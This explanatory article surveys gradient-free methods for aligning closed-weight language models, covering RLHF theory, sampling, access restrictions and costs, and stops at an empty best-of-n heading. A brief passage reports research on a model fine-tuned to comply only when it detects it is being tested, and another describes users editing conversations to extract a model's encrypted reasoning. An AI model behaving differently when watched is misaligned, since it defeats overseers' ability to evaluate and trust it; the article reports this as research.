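# Aligning closed-weight language models from the outside: methods that need no gradients, and how to test them

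## What alignment by fine-tuning does, and what a method without gradients must imitate

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Aligning a model means changing how it answers so that it more often follows instructions, declines to help with crimes and gets its facts right. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further and requires access to the model's internal numbers. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, which means that outsiders can query them but cannot download, inspect or directly train them. An open-weight model is one that anybody with the hardware can download, run and fine-tune. A number of methods are therefore designed to change a closed-weight model's behaviour from the outside, by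 working on its inputs and outputs. They are meant to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, so we need to know what fine-tuning does to judge whether they succeed.

### A model as a distribution over answers

Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for each possible first token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats for each later token, given the prompt and the tokens already drawn, until the software draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a model as one distribution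 over complete texts, and this simplification is enough for nearly everything below.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the network uses to transform its input. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. To set the weights in training, the developer chooses a loss, a quantity that is large when the model does badly, and computes its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Adjusting the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss a little, and training repeats this step many times. Someone who cannot see the weights can neither compute this gradient nor apply it.

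In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a huge collection of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models could produce the fact, but they differ in which continuations are probable.

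### How fine-tuning changes the distribution

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of texts, in which each prompt is paired with an example answer written by a person. Each step makes the model more likely to produce the example answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

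People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A reward model turns such choices into a score. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

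P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If two responses have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is one point higher, and to 95% if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Their labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, the pretrained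 model of the same size, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. So in 2022 a prompt, which changes no weights, already closed part of the gap, though most of it remained. According to Lambert, developers now combine RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The reward for those tasks is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

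### The goal and its solution

Raising the reward is only half of what RLHF aims at. A model trained for reward alone, Korbak and colleagues point out, ends by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring text, and this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice it does not capture them perfectly. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, its scores become unreliable far away from them, and unrestrained training tends to find odd texts that score well by mistake. Developers therefore penalise distance from the starting model. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

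KL(q‖p) = sum over all answers y of q(y|x) · ln( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

Here p is the starting model and q the changed one. In words: draw answers from the changed model, note for each how many times more probable it has become, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if the two models agree on every answer, and infinite if the changed model can produce something to which the starting model gave no probability at all. The usual goal is to find the q that maximises

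(average reward of answers drawn from q) − β · KL(q‖p)

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. The solution has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

p∗(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

We get the tilted distribution p∗ by multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. We then divide by Z(x), the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

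Suppose someone asks whether a certain painkiller is safe with alcohol, and that the model has only three possible answers, which is an unrealistic simplification. With β = 1, the three products are 0.2 · e² = 1.478, 0.5 · e = 1.359 and 0.3 · 1 = 0.3. They sum to 3.137, and dividing each product by that sum gives the β = 1 column below.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Target, β = 5 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
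|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 0.200 | 2 | 0.247 | 0.471 | 0.732 |
| Correct but curt | 0.500 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.248 |
| False | 0.300 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.096 | 0.020 |

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β pushes it towards the answer with the highest reward. (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing, so a large β there means a strong tilt.) At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.9 to 1.375 and the KL divergence is 0.232, so the objective is 1.375 − 0.232 = 1.143. A model that always gave the careful answer would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be 1.609, so its objective would be 0.391, lower than the starting model's 0.9.

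No other distribution can beat 1.143. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the two-line proof. Substituting the formula for p∗ into the goal gives β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(q‖p∗) for any q. The first term does not depend on q, so a model falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution p∗. For example, the always-careful model's divergence from p∗ is ln(1/0.471), or about 0.75, and its shortfall, 1.143 − 0.391, is also about 0.75.

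Rafailov and colleagues built a fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on this formula. Solved for the reward, the formula expresses an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the answer is under the tuned model than under the starting model, plus a term in Z(x). Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate because it sums over all possible answers, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. DPO still needs gradients, and therefore access to the weights.

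### A target that does not mention weights

The formula for p∗ contains the starting probabilities, the reward and β, but not the weights. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate specifying the desired distribution from approximating it, two tasks that people conflate when they talk of "training". Fine-tuning approximates p∗ by searching for weights that produce a distribution close to it. Sampling methods leave the weights unchanged and try to produce draws that look as if they came from p∗. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) formulates the task of approximating p∗ in this second way, using only samples from the starting model and reward scores.

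In the three-answer example, suppose ten draws from the starting model contain two careful answers, five curt ones and three false ones. The user gives each draw the weight exp(r/β) and picks one at random in proportion to its weight. With β = 1, the chance of picking a careful answer is 2 · 7.39 divided by (2 · 7.39 + 5 · 2.72 + 3 · 1), which is 0.471, as in the table. This requires no gradients and no knowledge of the starting probabilities. Ten real draws will seldom match the starting proportions exactly, so the method is approximate and improves with more samples. Best-of-n is a simpler related method that samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the user only wants to rule something out, such as swear words in a customer-service bot, the target is the starting distribution with the offending answers removed. The user can sample from it exactly by discarding each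 offending answer and drawing again.

Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proves that any method that comes close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence must produce a distribution close to the tilted distribution p∗, however the method works internally. For supervised fine-tuning, *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that some prompt can bring a pretrained model's answers arbitrarily close to those of its fine-tuned version. But the proof makes idealised assumptions and relies on the model's capacity to simulate any computation, which does not help someone who has to write the prompt.

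The target itself limits how common a rare answer can become, even one with a high reward. Add a fourth answer to the example, with a reward of 5 and a starting probability of one in a million. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies that probability by nearly 50, and the answer is still rarer than one in 20,000. Coverage, the probability the starting model already gives to the wanted answers, therefore limits RLHF with a firm penalty as well as selection. It limits selection sooner, because a sampler cannot pick an answer it never draws. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, make this their main criticism of search by sampling. Their own method uses the gradients of the reward model, which the user holds, and keeps the language model frozen, meaning that its weights do not change.

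Real fine-tuned models also match p∗ only loosely. PPO approximates the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. An outside method aimed at p∗ could therefore in principle come closer to it than a fine-tuned model does.

### How much of the gap a method recovers

Experimenters usually compare the two by score. Suppose a starting model scores 40 on some test of behaviour, and its fine-tuned version 70. The same starting model, frozen, scores 61 with an add-on, which is a separate component placed before, after or beside it. Then

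gap recovered = (add-on − start) / (tuned − start) = (61 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 21/30 = 70%

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and calls it "gap closed". The better-known "performance gap recovered", from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), has the same form but uses the weak model's score as its baseline, because that paper studies how well a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The two percentages are therefore not comparable.

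The measure is noisy when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the floor and ceiling on a 500-question mathematics test were 11.4 and 19.6, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change the result by over two percentage points. The measure is meaningless when tuning does not help. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) omits the figure for one pair of models because the supposed ceiling, 0.891, was just below the floor, 0.894. An average can also hide large differences between evaluations. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% across five evaluations for their largest model, but their scores work out at about 53% on school arithmetic and about 121% on open-ended questions that invite common falsehoods.

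For a closed-weight model, the more basic problem is that one of the three scores is missing. Any customer can measure the 40 and the 61, but measuring the 70 requires fine-tuning the same model on the same data, which outsiders cannot do directly. Without that score, a gain of 21 points could be half of what fine-tuning would have achieved (if the tuned score were 82) or all of it (if it were 61).

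### What counts as aligned

All these scores measure behaviour, and in most of the experiments "aligned" refers only to behaviour. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful AI clearly attempts the task and asks for details it lacks. Honesty includes being calibrated, so that the AI is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and harmlessness includes refusing to assist in dangerous acts. A company may also measure whether its assistant follows a written policy, such as a rule against giving legal advice. Somebody has to judge whether the behaviour meets these standards. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Ouyang and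 colleagues say they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their labellers and researchers.

By this standard, a method can align a model without changing its weights. Askell and colleagues wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations, and it improved their models' scores on the three criteria taken together. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

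A model's behaviour can change on tests without a change in what it is disposed to do elsewhere. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions and pressure that mounted over several turns. Most of the models showed weaknesses that single-question tests miss. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a model that complies everywhere from one that complies only when tested. As an illustration, he fine-tuned a small Llama model so that it complied perfectly when the signs of evaluation were explicit and less reliably when they were implicit. The example shows that fine-tuning does not rule out such behaviour, but because he produced the behaviour deliberately, it is not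 evidence of how common it is.

An add-on leaves the frozen model underneath unchanged, so removing the add-on restores the old answers. Whether training reaches deeper is an empirical question, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test. The experimenter disturbs a trained model for some time, stops, and measures whether its behaviour recovers in settings that do not repeat the original prompt or reward. For comparison, the experimenter repeats the procedure on a second model that matches the first one's test results through a prompt alone.

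## Why methods that need only outputs are attractive, and what the case assumes

The provider's interface determines which of these methods a customer can use. Customers reach a closed-weight model through an API (application programming interface), which takes requests from their software and returns the model's answers. Some APIs return more than the answer, and some providers will train a copy of the model for a customer.

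| Level of access | What the customer gets | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Text in, text out | Rewriting the prompt, choosing among several answers, correcting or blocking an answer |
| Probabilities | Also the model's probabilities for some or all possible next tokens | Also scoring an answer by its probability, and shifting the probabilities with small tuned models |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A copy that the provider trains on the customer's data and keeps on its own servers | Fine-tuning by the provider's recipe, and so a matched fine-tuned baseline |
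| Full weights | The parameters themselves | Any kind of training, and changes to the network's internal computations |

The levels of access are not strictly ordered, since a provider can offer fine-tuning without returning probabilities. Output-only access also varies between APIs. Some let customers adjust how tokens are sampled or write the opening words of the answer, and others do not.

The case for working with outputs alone makes five assumptions. The first is that outsiders cannot train the strongest models, and that access to them is narrowing. The second is that companies deploying these models need rules that the provider's training does not supply. The third is that the frozen model can already produce the behaviour they want. The fourth is that one add-on works with many models and survives upgrades, and the fifth is that it costs less than training. A method could still be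 worth having if the last two assumptions were false, but it could not bring out behaviour that the model is unable to produce.

### Premise 1: outsiders cannot train these models, and access is narrowing

Access to closed models widened for a while. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and GPT-4o a year later, and in December 2023 it began returning token probabilities for its chat models. It is now withdrawing fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs from anyone. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a version trained on the last possible day would last little more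 than a week. OpenAI's notice covers only the self-serve platform, so it could still make private arrangements with large customers.

Google has slowly moved the other way. In the first half of 2026, a customer whose service ran on fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to plan a migration when no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after the model came out. That month, the same notes describe the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon at length but mention no tuning for them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce five new models between late September and early November, also without fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore train some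 closed models, but usually only some time after release, and seldom the strongest ones.

The premise also concerns what the APIs accept and return. The table shows this for late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The entry on Gemini's probabilities comes from a forum reply.

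| Models | Token probabilities | Temperature | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No setting listed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | No setting listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No setting listed | No | Error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored | Error |

Providers first restricted token probabilities in 2024, after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these probabilities leak details of the model's internals. OpenAI still returns them for its cheaper GPT-6 models if the customer turns off the reasoning that the models otherwise write before answering. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also documents a setting for them, but J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6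 Flash)* that it worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and not on the newer models. Someone replied on the forum that this was intended behaviour for the whole 3.x series. On 18 September 2026, Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to people who had used them before, so new Gemini users have no obvious way to get token probabilities. Without them, nobody can run the methods that shift token probabilities, and anyone who wants to know how likely an answer was has to estimate it by sampling many times.

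Temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105; at T = 2, they become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. People who choose among several answers often raise the temperature to get more variety, and people who run tests lower it to get repeatable results. If users can't set the temperature, both groups can still draw varied answers at the default setting, but they can't adjust how much the answers vary.

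Providers removed control over temperature in steps. In 2025 Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top_p (which discards the least probable tokens), but not both. According to Kim's *Claude Opus 4.7*, outright refusal began with that model's release on 16 April 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* still only advised leaving temperature at 1.0, because lower values could make the model loop. Google deprecated the setting on 21 July, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any value the customer sends. The software developer Schmalbach points out on his blog that an old request can then remain valid even though the setting no longer has any effect. An experimenter who compared two temperatures on that model would find no difference and get no warning. It is less clear whether the setting works on the newest Gemini models, since Neon, which resells access, lists temperature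 as supported for Gemini 4 Argon on one of its endpoints.

Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the API now returns an error for the setting that asked for several answers in one request. To sample n answers, a customer has to send the same request n times.

A prefilled answer is an opening that the customer writes and the model continues. Prefilling lets an add-on stop an answer partway, replace a bad sentence and have the model continue from there. It also lets a search procedure build an answer in pieces, keeping the best piece each time. Anthropic accepted prefills on Sonnet 4.5, which it plans to retire on 30 November 2026, but has rejected them on Sonnet models since 4.6. Google also tells developers to remove them. Anthropic suggests instead quoting the unfinished answer in a new user message and asking the model to continue, but this changes the prompt and therefore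 the probabilities of the possible continuations.

The most recent restriction affects multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back with each later request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if anything before a block has changed since the model produced it, including the earlier messages, the tools and the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). The check applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other models. Anthropic says it added the check to prevent distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another, because a user could edit the conversation before a block to get the model to decrypt and print its reasoning.

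An add-on now fails this check if it rewrites the system prompt at every turn or repairs an answer from several turns ago. Based on Anthropic's description, an add-on that corrects each answer before the next request goes out should pass, because no later block depends on the uncorrected text yet. The customer can also add new instructions in a later message instead of editing the old ones, or have the API drop the affected blocks. If the API drops them, the model answers without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can use many more tokens.

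The first premise is broadly true, but it helps the case less than its advocates might hope, because the restrictions that make fine-tuning hard to get also rule out many ways of working from the outside. The only methods that still work on every model in the table are changing the prompt, drawing whole answers at the default settings, and checking or rewriting finished text. Even with these methods, someone who collects many thousands of answers to train an add-on may find it hard to convince the provider that this is not distillation.

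### Premise 2: deployers need rules that the provider's training does not supply

A pharmacy chain may want an assistant that never states a dose without quoting the leaflet, and a bank may want one that never comments on a named share. A provider that sells one model to everybody has little reason to train either rule into it. Deployers also answer for what their users do. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced profiles for end customers, so that it can take enforcement action against one of them instead of the deployer's whole organisation. Google Cloud added labels in November that identify the user behind a request. Without such labels, one abusive user can put the whole account at risk, so the deployer has a reason to run its own checks.

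If a deployer can get the behaviour they want by writing a rule in the system prompt, they don't need a more elaborate method. Providers train their models to follow deployers' instructions, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at this than any of its earlier models.

Sometimes a rule in the system prompt is enough, and since a system prompt is itself an output-only method, and the easiest one to use, it is the right thing to try first. But the model reads that rule alongside everything else in its input, including messages from users who want to break it. Most of the models that Petrova and Burden tested had weaknesses under that kind of pressure. Better instruction-following also extends to instructions the deployer never wrote. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive to directions in files it has access to, and strongly recommends auditing those files. A separate filter that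 reads only the finished answer is harder for a user to manipulate. Google sells a policy engine that lets customers write their own rules and apply them to their AI agents, so it evidently sees a market for separate enforcement.

An outside layer can only add to the provider's rules. For example, if the provider blocks a security firm's request to analyse a piece of malware, a corrector has no answer to improve.

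### Premise 3: the frozen model can already produce the wanted behaviour

The best-known argument for this premise comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

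That is a lot to get from 1,000 examples, although the first figure also means that GPT-4 won 57% of comparisons. The safety results were weaker: the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. LIMA also changed the weights, so it is evidence that a little training can achieve a lot, but only indirect evidence that one can do without training.

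Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, aligned pretrained models with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. They first compared Llama-2-7b-chat, an aligned model, with the pretrained model it came from. At each position in the aligned model's answers, they checked how the pretrained model ranked the aligned model's token. It was the pretrained model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. They then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with general instructions and three worked examples, and gave it to pretrained models. GPT-4 graded the answers to 1,000 test questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70b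 with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's RLHF-trained version.

The 92% agreement in the token comparison does not mean that a sampler will soon draw a good answer. At each position, the pretrained model was given the aligned model's text up to that point, so it never had to produce that text itself. Small disagreements also compound. If about 8 tokens in a 100-token answer lie outside the top three, and the pretrained model gives each of them a probability of 0.02 (a figure chosen for illustration), those tokens alone multiply the answer's probability by 0.02⁸, or about one in 40 trillion. Many other answers may be just as good, so the total probability of drawing a good one is much higher than that, but it may still be too low for a sampler to find one quickly. A prompt like URIAL instead raises the probability of good answers in general before any sampling takes place.

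Later work disputes both how broadly the hypothesis applies and how well the prompt works. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on two established tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. It scored lower than fine-tuned versions of the same models, and adding more examples to the prompt did not close the gap. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. The models' style stopped changing early, while their accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tasks kept rising with more examples. They argue that judging models by which answer people prefer, as LIMA did, rewards style and so makes the hypothesis look better supported than it is.

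The evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models when each got one attempt at a problem, but the starting models solved more problems when each got many attempts. This suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent, as sampling with a good checker also does. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and reported that it could solve some problems its starting model failed on every attempt.

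Most of these experiments began with pretrained models, whereas a deployer of a closed-weight model begins with one that the provider has already aligned. This should help with tone, format and extra caution, because such a model already writes orderly answers and a short instruction often changes them. It hurts when the deployer wants behaviour that the provider trained against. The premise is most plausible for manner and restraint, and least plausible for skills or facts that the model lacks. It is therefore useful to test it for one rule and one model at a time, and a deployer can start by sampling a few dozen answers and counting how many comply.

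### Premise 4: one add-on serves many models and survives upgrades

An add-on that reads and writes text can be used with any model that does the same, and published correctors have improved models they were not trained on. A fine-tuned version, by contrast, is tied to its base model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the tuned versions, and the customer has to train again on the replacement.

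Providers replace their models often. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it eight weeks later, and now automatically routes requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An add-on tested on 3.7 in September was therefore running on a different model by mid-October, even if its owner had not planned a migration.

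An add-on written for one version of a model may not work on another, because versions respond differently to the same text. With Claude Fable 5.1, a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the model from reasoning at length. In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of line did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. An add-on can also become unnecessary. Anthropic notes in *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* that prompts developers wrote to work around earlier models' trouble with charts and screenshots may no longer be needed. Google Cloud tells customers that most applications need few changes when they move to a new Gemini version, but that some need new prompts and it is hard to predict which without testing.

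All three companies recommend testing, but that does not guarantee that an add-on will keep working on a new model. How well it transfers probably depends on how much it needs from the API. A filter that looks for forbidden content in finished answers needs only text. A prompt optimised for one version's quirks may stop working on the next, and an add-on that depended on prefills or probabilities may not run at all. Even an add-on that runs can do harm. For example, a corrector trained on an older model's mistakes may start to rewrite answers that were already right. The defensible premise is that checking an old add-on on a new model is still necessary but usually costs less than training again.

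### Premise 5: it costs less than training

Training costs money once, while most add-ons cost money on every query, so which is cheaper depends on the number of queries. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a query with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.004 + $0.010 = $0.014.

Nobody sells fine-tuning of Opus 5.5, so any price for training it is an assumption. Google bills for the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of passes over it (*About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*). Three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens. At $25 per million, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o in 2024, training would cost $750. OpenAI also charged 50% more for queries to a tuned model at that time, which here would add $0.007 per query.

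The other rows are based on Opus 5.5's prices, except for the corrector's figures, which are guesses for a small model on rented hardware. The longer prompt adds 1,500 tokens of instructions. "Cached" means the provider stores that part of the prompt and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. The best-of-8 figures include the cost of seven extra answers but not the cost of the reward model that chooses among the eight.

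| Method | Extra one-off cost | Extra cost per query | Total extra, 10,000 queries | Total extra, 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $750 | $0.0070 | $820 | $7,750 |
| Longer prompt | $0 | $0.0060 | $60 | $6,000 |
| Longer prompt, cached | $0 | $0.0003 | $3 | $300 |
| Small corrector | $100 | $0.0010 | $110 | $1,100 |
| Best-of-8 | $0 | $0.0980 | $980 | $98,000 |

A cheap add-on costs less than fine-tuning at any volume, because the tuned model's surcharge per query is higher than the add-on's cost. Best-of-8 becomes more expensive than fine-tuning after 750 / (0.098 − 0.007), or about 8,200 queries, which a busy service handles in a day. Without the surcharge, fine-tuning would become cheaper than the uncached prompt after 125,000 queries and cheaper than the corrector after 650,000.

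Reasoning makes sampling even more expensive, because providers bill it as output and customers cannot switch it off on Opus 5.5. If each answer uses 2,000 reasoning tokens, the seven extra answers cost about $0.38 per query instead of $0.098. Caching and Anthropic's half-price batch service lower the cost, but batches suit only work that can wait. Users also wait longer, because a filter or corrector that needs the whole answer cannot show the first words while the model is still writing the rest.

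The table leaves out human work, which may well be the largest cost. At $5 per example, the 10,000 in the training set would cost $50,000, far more than the $750. But a corrector or reward model also needs examples, so it saves this money only if it needs fewer of them or if someone has already published a suitable model. Prompts have the clearest advantage, since a person can write one in an afternoon. The premise holds for prompts and usually for small correctors. For sampling, it holds only at low volume or for the few queries important enough to justify eight answers.

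### The provider's own safeguards, and open-weight models

Access to a closed model comes with the safety systems around it. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous or forbidden material and stop the response. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists classifier categories for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns a refusal and can name the category. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour while customers use it.

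For the harms these safeguards cover, the provider has advantages that no outsider can match: it can read reasoning that customers receive only in encrypted form, train the model and the classifiers together, and see attacks on thousands of customers at once. A deployer who adds a bioweapons filter behind Anthropic's is therefore mostly duplicating work.

Customers, however, cannot inspect the classifiers and have little say in what they block. Anthropic says benign work can trigger refusals in the general category. The restrictions also change between models; Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5 did. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false alarms. Someone who samples eight answers to a question about pathogens may therefore pay for eight refusals.

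Classifiers complicate experiments as well. A customer can have Anthropic automatically pass some declined requests to another model, so that Claude Sonnet 5 answers certain questions put to Sonnet 5.5. A score obtained that way measures the combined output of two models and several classifiers. An add-on that appears to make the model safer may add nothing on prompts the provider already blocked.

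The other alternative is to switch to an open model, which no longer requires owning the hardware. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes full fine-tuning for Llama 3.3 70B and, for Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4.7 Flash, a cheaper method that trains only a small number of parameters. Training examples are limited to 8,192 tokens, or 2,048 for Llama 4 Scout, far fewer than the million tokens that current closed models accept. But the deployer gets every setting that closed APIs have withdrawn, can measure a matched fine-tuned baseline, and can keep the same version indefinitely.

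Open models trail the best closed ones in ability, and their deployers have to supply the safeguards that a closed provider includes in the price. Neither drawback matters much for a narrow task that a tuned 70-billion-parameter open model already does well, so an elaborate add-on for a closed model is hard to justify there. The case for working from the outside is strongest when the task needs a closed model's extra ability and the model can already follow the rule the deployer wants, but doesn't do so reliably.

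## Choosing among several answers

A customer with output-only access can still use best-of-n, which means sending the prompt n times, scoring each answer, and returning the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually a reward model that the customer runs, but it can also be a program that tests generated code or a classifier that checks a single rule. BBox-Adapter trains a small scorer for one particular closed model, and weak-to-strong search scores unfinished answers with a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned.

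### The distribution that best-of-n produces

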